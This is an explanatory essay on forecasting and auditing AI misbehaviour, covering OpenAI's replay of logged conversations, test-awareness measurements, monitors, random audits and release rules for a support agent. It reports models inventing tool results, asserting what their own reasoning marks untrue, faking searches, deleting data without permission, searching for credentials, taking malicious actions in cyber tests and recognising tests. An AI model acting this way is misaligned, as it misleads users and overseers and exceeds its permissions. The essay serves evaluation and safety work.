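A firm that already runs an AI system can use its own logs as a source of realistic tasks. Before releasing a new model, it can give the model last month's requests and check the replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method, which they call *deployment simulation*, at OpenAI in 2026 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They forecast how often a new model would misbehave, for example by inventing the result of a web search. The forecasts were good at predicting large changes, but on average they were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

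### How the simulation works

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the old model's reply and everything after it. Software has already removed account identifiers and identifying details.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply to each message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
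4. The researchers settle the list of categories and the grading instructions. A language model grades every reply, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader marks the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories, some of disallowed content, such as hate, and some of misleading behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers on the Enterprise plan, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates describe only part of real work.

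The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes the next day, so the main forecasts were made without seeing them, although the model was already in use.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The first comparison was with *challenging prompts*, a set of real requests on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used them in its release decisions. They cover nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall:

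| Actual change in the rate | Replay | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Replay's advantage comes entirely from the large changes. The challenging prompts missed six of these, including three in extremist content. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts about extremist content, so those prompts could not show a change, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without that category, replay caught 9 of 10 large changes and the challenging prompts caught 7.

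The second comparison was with simply reusing the previous model's rate, which requires no simulation. These are five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
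| Stating as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in misstated tool results almost exactly. It predicted that the last two behaviours would become less common, but both became more common, and its forecast for the last one was too low by a factor of 21.

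Replay was more accurate than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). Williams and colleagues emphasise the categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, where replay was closer in eight of 11. It was closer in three of the other nine. But a developer deciding on a release doesn't know which rates will change, and the old rate is bound to do badly in categories chosen because their rates moved away from it.

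OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the published rates show that the old rates were also typically off by a factor of 1.5, and by a factor of about five at most. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and outcomes on a logarithmic scale, over all three releases. The correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, it works out at 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old rates.

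Replay was more accurate in six of nine categories than rates estimated from the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.047). Before making this comparison, the researchers had seen the outcomes and corrected an error that had weakened the challenging-prompts estimates, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory. The forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release did not clearly beat either alternative.

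To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the conversations are the same, any difference from its live rate must come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors were of this kind. If the simulation had reproduced live conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

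By July, replay was part of OpenAI's routine reporting. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed the old and new models on the same conversations to forecast the relative change. If the simulation misses half of each model's failures, the ratio between their failure rates is still right. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the typical error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misleading behaviour. OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against live rates, because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. Keeping a copy of the old procedure until the results are in would let a firm measure how good its forecasts were.

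### A new failure found by replay

The browser-as-calculator behaviour, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Nobody had a test for it, because no earlier model was known to do it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found the behaviour, so the audit would have revealed it before release. The new model produced the failure in response to ordinary questions, so the old conversations did not need to contain it.

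This single success involved a fairly common failure, and the researchers call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. Their audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so they conclude that no such behaviour occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain 20 cases on average and almost certainly at least ten. Their conclusion depends on the audit catching every behaviour that occurs at least ten times, which they did not test.

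### Coding agents and simulated tools

A chat reply can be regenerated from the conversation alone, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other services. The files may have changed since the original task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model produce the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

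- the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

They tested the simulations' realism on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated run and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was itself based on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might still find differences. The original run also helps less when the new model takes a different route, which is when its behaviour is most likely to differ.

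OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a 53% reduction, but with counts this small the true figure could be from about 30% to 70%. Searching for credentials was more common with Astra. OpenAI warns that these tasks show more about use inside the company than about use by its customers.

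There is some evidence that such comparisons carry over to live use. Replay predicted more serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of Sol, but it doesn't give the live figures.

### Whether models recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate its failure rate in real use. Replay should reduce this problem because the messages come from real users. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of live conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of traditional evaluations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py" made many of the evaluations recognisable.

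That experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The researchers also searched the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test. They found such statements in 0.018% of live conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of tests for scheming.

The results for newer models are less reassuring. In the coding replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the difference may be that Astra's reasoning mentions tests more often in every setting. Only data from Astra's own live traffic could show whether this is so. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

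Reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise one. The newsletter Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate of test awareness may be higher than the measured rate. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, in tests Apollo built. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

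### What replay misses

OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Weighted searches, described earlier, could find some rarer failures, but only on kinds of requests already in the logs.

Replaying logged traffic doesn't test new uses. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Everyday coding tasks would seldom create that situation, so replaying them reveals little about how Astra would act in it. If customers start using a more capable model for cybersecurity work, a forecast of malicious actions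 based on last month's traffic will be too low.

The simulation also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated more turns and found no meaningful improvement. But the conversation before the simulated reply was still with the old model. If the new model asks more questions or agrees more readily, people may gradually change what they tell it, and replaying old conversations won't show that.

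The grader's errors are harder to notice because the same grader marks replies before and after release. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all of them but also flags 1 in 10,000 good replies. It will report about 20 failures per 100,000 both times, so the forecast will match the measured outcome even though both are about twice the true rate. People have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged replies to find the error. The grader also relies on the chain of thought to identify some categories of failure, so it may miss more failures in a model that writes less of it.

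#### A trial with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues used WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older models in exchange for sharing their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When two models were compared, the forecasts were right about which would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, while guessing would be right in 50%.

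Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the trial to five models. Given the old conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in live use, although WildChat's users wrote those conversations before anyone had seen the behaviour. But 5% of the forecasts were off by more than a factor of 11. The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with agents, such as inventing tool results. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average error they report for all eight categories of misleading behaviour, which include these six. The two figures may average the errors differently.

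WildChat is a poor match for current work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Outsiders could use it to roughly compare different companies' chatbots, but it can't replace a firm's own logs. The shop's owner has those logs and could replay them without help from the model's developer.

### Random audits after release

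Once a system is in use, its owner can measure reliability directly by checking a random sample of finished requests. The sample has to be random because complaints come only from customers who noticed a mistake and bothered to write, and a customer who was wrongly refused a refund may believe the agent.

Suppose the shop's agent is right 88% of the time and a member of staff checks 100 random requests a week. Chance alone will produce 20 or more failures in about 1.5% of weeks, so an alarm set at 20 will go off falsely a little less than once a year. If reliability drops to 80%, the alarm has a 54% chance of going off in the first week and a 96% chance within four. A drop to 85% would take nine weeks to detect on average. A *cumulative sum chart*, which adds up the excess failures from week to week, usually detects a small lasting drop sooner, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out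 over time.

Some firms also have software check every conversation. OpenAI does this for all of Astra's tool use, partly to stop harmful actions and partly to see what the model does. The monitor misses some failures, so the number of flags doesn't give the failure rate. Suppose it flags 200 of 100,000 conversations, and staff find that 120 of those are real failures. They then check 1,000 random unflagged conversations and find two more failures. This suggests that the monitor missed about 200 failures among the 99,800 unflagged conversations, for a total of about 320. But an estimate based on two cases is imprecise, and the number missed could be anywhere from about 24 to 720.

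If monitoring raises fewer flags, the system may have improved or its failures may have become harder to detect. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models, so the second explanation is a real possibility for Astra.

### Detecting drift and recomputing the figure

*Drift* is a distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. When only the mix of tasks changes, the owner can detect it from the request log alone. If account recovery grows from 10% to 15% of the shop's requests and order status shrinks by the same amount, reliability falls by 2.9 points. With 3,000 requests a month, account recovery's share varies by chance by only about one point either way, so the owner would notice the change in the first month. The weekly audit would probably take much longer to show it.

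Rates also vary when nobody has changed the model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that the typical variation during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. The difference between models was greater only in the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI had updated the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. A firm that compares the week before an update with the week after could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the update. It should monitor the rate for several normal weeks before setting an alarm, since the 1.5% above accounts only for random sampling variation.

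The owner doesn't need to start again every time something changes:

| What changed | Where it shows first | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its tools | The plan for the update | Every rate, by replay before the update and audit after it |
| The mix of known requests | The request log | The weighted average, with more checks if a rarely tested type has grown |
| A new type of request | Requests that fit no existing type | The rate for that type, from new checks |
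| The right answer | The shop's own policy decisions | The affected types, without the outdated checks |
| Nothing known | The audit alarm | The overall rate, from a larger random sample |

A supplier may update a hosted model without telling its customers. The owner can watch for this by sending the agent the same 100 old requests every week, with simulated tools so that it doesn't issue real refunds. A lasting change in the results then points to a change in the system.

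### Incident reports

Many failures become public through news reports. Rabanser and colleagues cite three cases, in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These cases are enough to refute a claim that such failures can't happen.

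None of the three cases gives a failure rate, because a rate also requires the number of times the failure could have happened. For Replit, this would be the number of sessions in which the assistant had access to a live database and instructions not to change it. One deletion in 1,000 such sessions would be alarming, while one in 10 million might compare well with human programmers. For Operator, it would be the number of purchases that needed confirmation. In the New York case, anyone could measure a rate by asking the public chatbot a list of business questions and counting the wrong answers, although the result would apply only to similar questions.

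Counting reports doesn't solve the problem. If a product's use grows tenfold and its failure rate stays the same, there will be about ten times as many failures to report. Newspapers also prefer dramatic failures, and nobody reports the ones that go unnoticed. A deleted database is hard to miss, but a business owner who follows advice to do something illegal may not find out for years that it was against the law.

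Reports also seldom explain what the developer had tested. Rabanser and colleagues write that all three systems had seemed capable in internal assessments, but they don't describe those assessments. The Replit failure might have been of a type that no test contained, or so rare that a good test would probably have missed it. The developer might also have found it in testing and released the product anyway. These explanations call for different remedies.

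A firm can learn much more from an incident if it knows how often the system was used. Suppose a supplier claims that its agent deletes data without permission less than once in 10 million sessions, and the agent does so within the first 100,000. If the claim were true, the chance of that would be at most 1%. The firm can then search its logs for sessions with the same conditions as the incident, count them, and replay a random selection in a copy of the system where nothing real can be deleted.

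## Combining a random sample with targeted tests

The shop's owner can combine these methods in one test plan, using a random sample of live requests to estimate reliability and searches and generated cases to find failures to repair. The owner starts by reading the request log to see what kinds of request come in, which can be done before anyone has checked an answer.

### How much of the work nobody has seen

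Suppose the owner sorts 500 logged requests into narrow kinds, such as "refund to an expired card", and 15 of these kinds occur only once. The *Good–Turing rule* estimates the share of live requests whose kind is missing from the log by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of logged requests, which gives 15/500, or 3%. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

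Of the 500 requests in the log, 15 are the only one of their kind. Each of those would have been new if it had arrived last. The next live request has nearly the same chance of being new, about 15 in 500, which is why the rule works.

The estimate is slightly too high on average, but its random error is a bigger problem. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.62/*n*. For 500 requests, that means a typical error of up to 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The error is usually smaller. If eight other kinds occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the unseen share could plausibly be as high as 5%. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), a longer log is sure to make the estimate accurate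 relative to the unseen share only under some assumptions about the distribution.

The estimate also depends on how narrowly the owner defines a kind. It is zero with only the four broad types, because none occurs just once, and close to 100% if every new wording counts as a new kind. Each kind should be narrow enough that the agent succeeds at about the same rate throughout it, and the owner should settle the definitions before counting. The estimate also assumes that future traffic resembles the log, so it doesn't account for requests about a product launched next month.

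A test set with a case of every kind of request in the log would have an estimated task coverage of 97%. A random sample of live requests has no such gap on average, because it can also include the rare kinds. But it will include very few of them, so it could easily miss a serious failure that occurs only in rare kinds of request.

### Spreading 500 checks over four types

Next, the owner draws live requests at random from each of the four types and has staff check the answers. A type with live share *w*, success rate *r* and *n* checks adds *w*²*σ*²/*n* to the variance of the overall estimate, where *σ* = √(*r*(1 − *r*)) is the standard deviation of a single check. One more check reduces that term by about *w*²*σ*²/*n*². The best split makes this reduction the same for every type, which happens when *n* is proportional to *wσ*. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*.

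| Task type | Live share | Standard deviation | Share × deviation | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 40% | 0.14 | 0.056 | 115 |
| Returns | 30% | 0.20 | 0.059 | 121 |
| Billing disputes | 20% | 0.40 | 0.080 | 164 |
| Account recovery | 10% | 0.49 | 0.049 | 100 |

At the success rates in the original example, the agent would get 400 of these 500 requests right, or 80%. The rate is lower than in the original example because the plan includes many hard requests by design. Weighting each type's success rate by its share of live requests brings the figure back to 88.0%.

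The standard error of the 88.0% depends on how the owner spreads the checks:

| How the 500 checks are spread | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Original archive sample, reweighted | 2.6 points |
| At random from all live requests | 1.5 points |
| In proportion to live share | 1.2 points |
| Equally, 125 per type | 1.1 points |
| In proportion to share × deviation | 1.1 points |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer relying on five account-recovery requests. Once every type has a reasonable number of checks, the exact split hardly matters here, so the owner, who has to guess the deviations in advance, can be somewhat wrong about them. If the agent's true rate on order status were 94% instead of 98%, the planned split would still give a standard error of 1.3 points.

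A type with no failures so far has an estimated deviation of zero, so the formula would give it no further checks. The owner can avoid this by setting a minimum number of checks for each type, or by checking about 20 requests of each type first and then allocating the rest.

### Correcting a model judge with a few human checks

A language model could judge every reply for much less than staff can, but its errors don't average out. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human-checked sample to measure those errors and subtract them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

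corrected rate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate − human rate, both on the small sample)

Suppose staff check 300 random live replies and accept 264 of them, or 88%. The judge accepts those 264 plus 18 that staff rejected, or 94%, so its rate is 6 percentage points too high. It also accepts 94% of another 10,000 random replies that nobody has checked. Subtracting the 6 points gives a corrected rate of 88%.

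The standard error of the combined estimate has one term for each sample. Here it is √(0.0564/300 + 0.0564/10,000), or 1.4 points. With the 300 human checks alone, it would be 1.9 points. Staff would need about 545 checks to match the combined estimate without the judge, so the judge saves them about 245.

Without the correction, the owner would report 94%, give or take half a point, and be wrong by 6 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports a similar failure in comparisons of machine translation systems on six datasets. The 95% intervals based on one language-model judge alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

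When the large sample is much bigger than the small one, the share of human checks saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. In the shop's example the correlation is 0.68, so the saving is a little under half. A correlation of 0.3 would save only 9%. With a poor judge, the original formula can give a wider interval than the human checks alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixed this by giving the judge's marks a weight that shrinks when they carry little information.

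The basic method requires both samples to come from the same distribution, so staff can't check only the replies that look suspicious. The judge must also be fixed beforehand. If the owner rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with staff on the 300 replies, the owner needs a fresh 300 to measure its errors. If checks are spread unevenly over task types, the owner should correct for the judge's errors on each type separately, since a judge that is good at spotting wrong delivery dates may be poor at spotting a failed identity check.

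A few human checks per type are not enough. In simulations, Gao and colleagues found that with small human samples, the standard test can indicate a difference between systems too often. Their data covered only translation, so a support desk would have to measure its own savings.

They also advise a buyer comparing two agents to give both the same requests. Using different inputs for each system raised the variance of human-only comparisons in nearly every case, by an average of 16% on one dataset and 181% on another.

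### Known failures belong in a separate list

Suppose the owner combines 1,000 runs from a targeted search for failures, of which 200 failed, with 500 random live requests, of which 60 failed. The combined success rate is 82.7%. If a better search had found 600 failures in its 1,000 runs, the combined rate would be 56%, although the agent is the same. The combined rate depends mainly on how long and how skillfully someone searched.

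Subtracting the discovered failures from the 88% would also be wrong. If an agent mishandles database timeouts, a random sample already includes that failure about as often as it occurs in live use, so the owner would count it twice.

A separate list keeps the information that an average loses. This one uses the failures from earlier examples, plus one whose frequency nobody has estimated, and assumes 3,000 requests a month:

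| Failure | Severity | Estimated frequency | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer after a database timeout | Moderate | 5 in 1,000 requests | 15 a month |
| Misreads a pasted email thread | Minor | 8 in 10,000 | 2 or 3 a month |
| Discloses an address on a shared account | Severe | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 17 months |
| Resets a password after a failed identity check | Severe | Unknown | Unknown |

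The frequencies come from the log or from weighted searches, and each should have an interval.

Random checks can't replace the list. If none of the 115 order-status checks turns up a severe failure, the owner can say with 95% confidence only that such failures affect fewer than about 2.6% of those requests. With 1,200 order-status requests a month, there could still be up to about 30 severe failures each month.

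Severity ratings also help the owner decide where to search next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in its tests on tau-bench, the simulated customer-service desk. The researchers found this by reading transcripts, and the accuracy scores alone would not have shown it. A shop would naturally search for wrong refunds next.

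### How a test set wears out

Once the owner uses a test set to improve the agent, the agent's score on that set is no longer a fair estimate of its reliability. Suppose the owner tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions on the same 500 checks and keeps the version that scores highest. If all 20 have a true success rate of 88% and their results vary independently, the highest score will be about 90% on average. In practice the versions will fail on many of the same requests, which makes the inflation smaller, but each further round of tuning adds to it.

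Repairing individual failures distorts the reliability estimate more. If the owner adds an instruction for each of the 100 failed checks, the agent could eventually pass all 500 and still fail on other account-recovery requests. The owner can still use the set to check that old failures haven't come back, but no longer to estimate reliability.

The owner therefore needs two sets. One is for tuning and can include old failures, edge cases and anything a search turns up. The other is a random sample of live requests that nobody looks at until the release decision. It can then join the tuning set, and the next release gets a new sample. The shop can replace its sample more easily than the builders of a public benchmark can, because it receives new requests every day.

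Benchmark builders keep their questions secret instead. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale therefore held back the data for its new chemistry benchmark. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on blind datasets in a closed environment (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it doesn't prevent the selection effect if a developer can submit many versions and see each score.

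### A release rule

The owner can now decide which requests to give the agent, using three conditions set before the results come in:

1. For each task type, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the success rate reaches the level required for that type.
2. No unrepaired severe failure can reach customers through that type more often than an agreed limit. An unknown frequency counts as being over the limit.
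3. The upper estimate of the unseen share is below an agreed limit, such as 6%, and requests that fit no known kind go to staff.

The shop's owner might require more of account recovery than of order status because a mistake costs more:

| Task type | Right answers | Lower bound | Required | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 113 of 115 | 95% | 90% | Agent |
| Returns | 116 of 121 | 92% | 90% | Agent |
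| Billing disputes | 131 of 164 | 74% | 85% | Staff |
| Account recovery | 40 of 100 | 32% | 95% | Staff |

The agent would then handle 70% of requests and get about 97% of them right. Out of 1,000 live requests, staff would take 300, and the agent would fail on 20 of the other 700 instead of failing 120 times.

The second condition can still block the release, because customers with shared accounts ask about orders too. The owner might accept the risk of disclosing an address in one case every 17 months. Sending all shared accounts to staff until someone repairs the fault is safer.

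The third condition is the weakest because it depends on the software recognising a new kind of request. If it files a question about a new product under "returns", the agent will answer it anyway. The weekly audit then has to catch the error.

The bounds also depend on how cautious the owner wants to be. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too high, so with four types the chance that at least one is too high can approach 19%. Stricter bounds that reduce this joint risk to 5% would put the bound for returns just under 90%, so staff would keep handling returns. An owner who chooses between the two sets of bounds after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one that lets returns pass.

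### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but it doesn't appear to have published a final version. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft suggests reporting results for individual items as well as averages, and describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice.

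That would help the owner run a model judge and report its results properly, but not decide which live requests to sample or what result is good enough for release. Princeton University asks NIST to also recommend that evaluators report how severe failures are. Its researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet a reliability target for each category of consequence before entering service, and they suggest that similar thresholds could inform decisions to deploy AI. The shop's separate requirements for each task type are a simple version of this.

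The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, works on similar guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and advises evaluators to compare automated scoring with human judgements on a representative sample. Prediction-powered inference needs the same comparison and uses it to correct the result. The guide doesn't cover red teaming or how to interpret results, so it has no release rule either.

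In the Australian Government's technical standard, Statement 28 (*Test for safety, robustness, and reliability*) calls for targeted tests. Agencies must test a system under load, feed it incorrect or harmful inputs, inject faults, simulate edge cases and run it under extreme conditions for an extended period. They should also carry out adversarial testing. Statement 28 sets no sampling method or required success rate, so an agency could meet its criteria without learning how often the system gets ordinary requests right.

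NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework is closer to the shop's plan, since ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released for comment in November, addresses a different question: how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

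### What a small team can afford

Checking 500 replies at three minutes each takes 25 hours, not counting the time needed to sort the log or search for failures. Many teams will consider that too much. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams with agents in use, and most had no test set with expected answers. NIST describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

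But a small, well-planned sample can be more useful than a large convenient one. If the owner checked only 100 live requests, split as 23, 24, 33 and 20, the work would take five hours and the standard error would be 2.4 points, slightly lower than the 2.6 points from reweighting all 500 archived requests.

A sample of 100 checks is too small to support the release rule for every type. Even if the agent got all 23 order-status requests right, the lower bound would be 88%, and reaching 90% takes at least 29 checks without a failure. A small team could therefore use its first checks on order status alone, release the agent for that 40% of requests, and use the weekly audits to gather evidence for the next type. The team could also start searching for severe failures with an afternoon of tests on refunds and identity checks, since one severe failure justifies a repair.

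### The case for one number

A manager can follow a single figure from month to month, and a buyer can write it into a contract. The owner can also use it to choose between agents when a table shows that one is better at returns and another at billing disputes. Combining those results into one figure requires weighting the two kinds of task, and the sensible default is to weight each by its share of live work. Mouzouni's reliability level is quick enough to measure that a firm with no other test could have one by the end of the day.

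These arguments support reporting a single number, as long as it comes from live requests and has an interval. Making that number the only condition for release is riskier. The shop's 88.0% has a lower bound of about 86%, so the agent would pass a rule requiring 85% overall and be allowed to handle every request, including the account recoveries it gets wrong 60% of the time.

A single target can also lead a supplier to improve the wrong tasks. Raising order status from 98% to 100% improves the overall figure by 0.8 points, and so does raising account recovery from 40% to 48%. A supplier paid on the overall figure will choose whichever is easier, even though failures on account recovery do far more harm. The owner could put the 88% in the supplier's contract and still require 95% on account recovery before the agent handles any of it.
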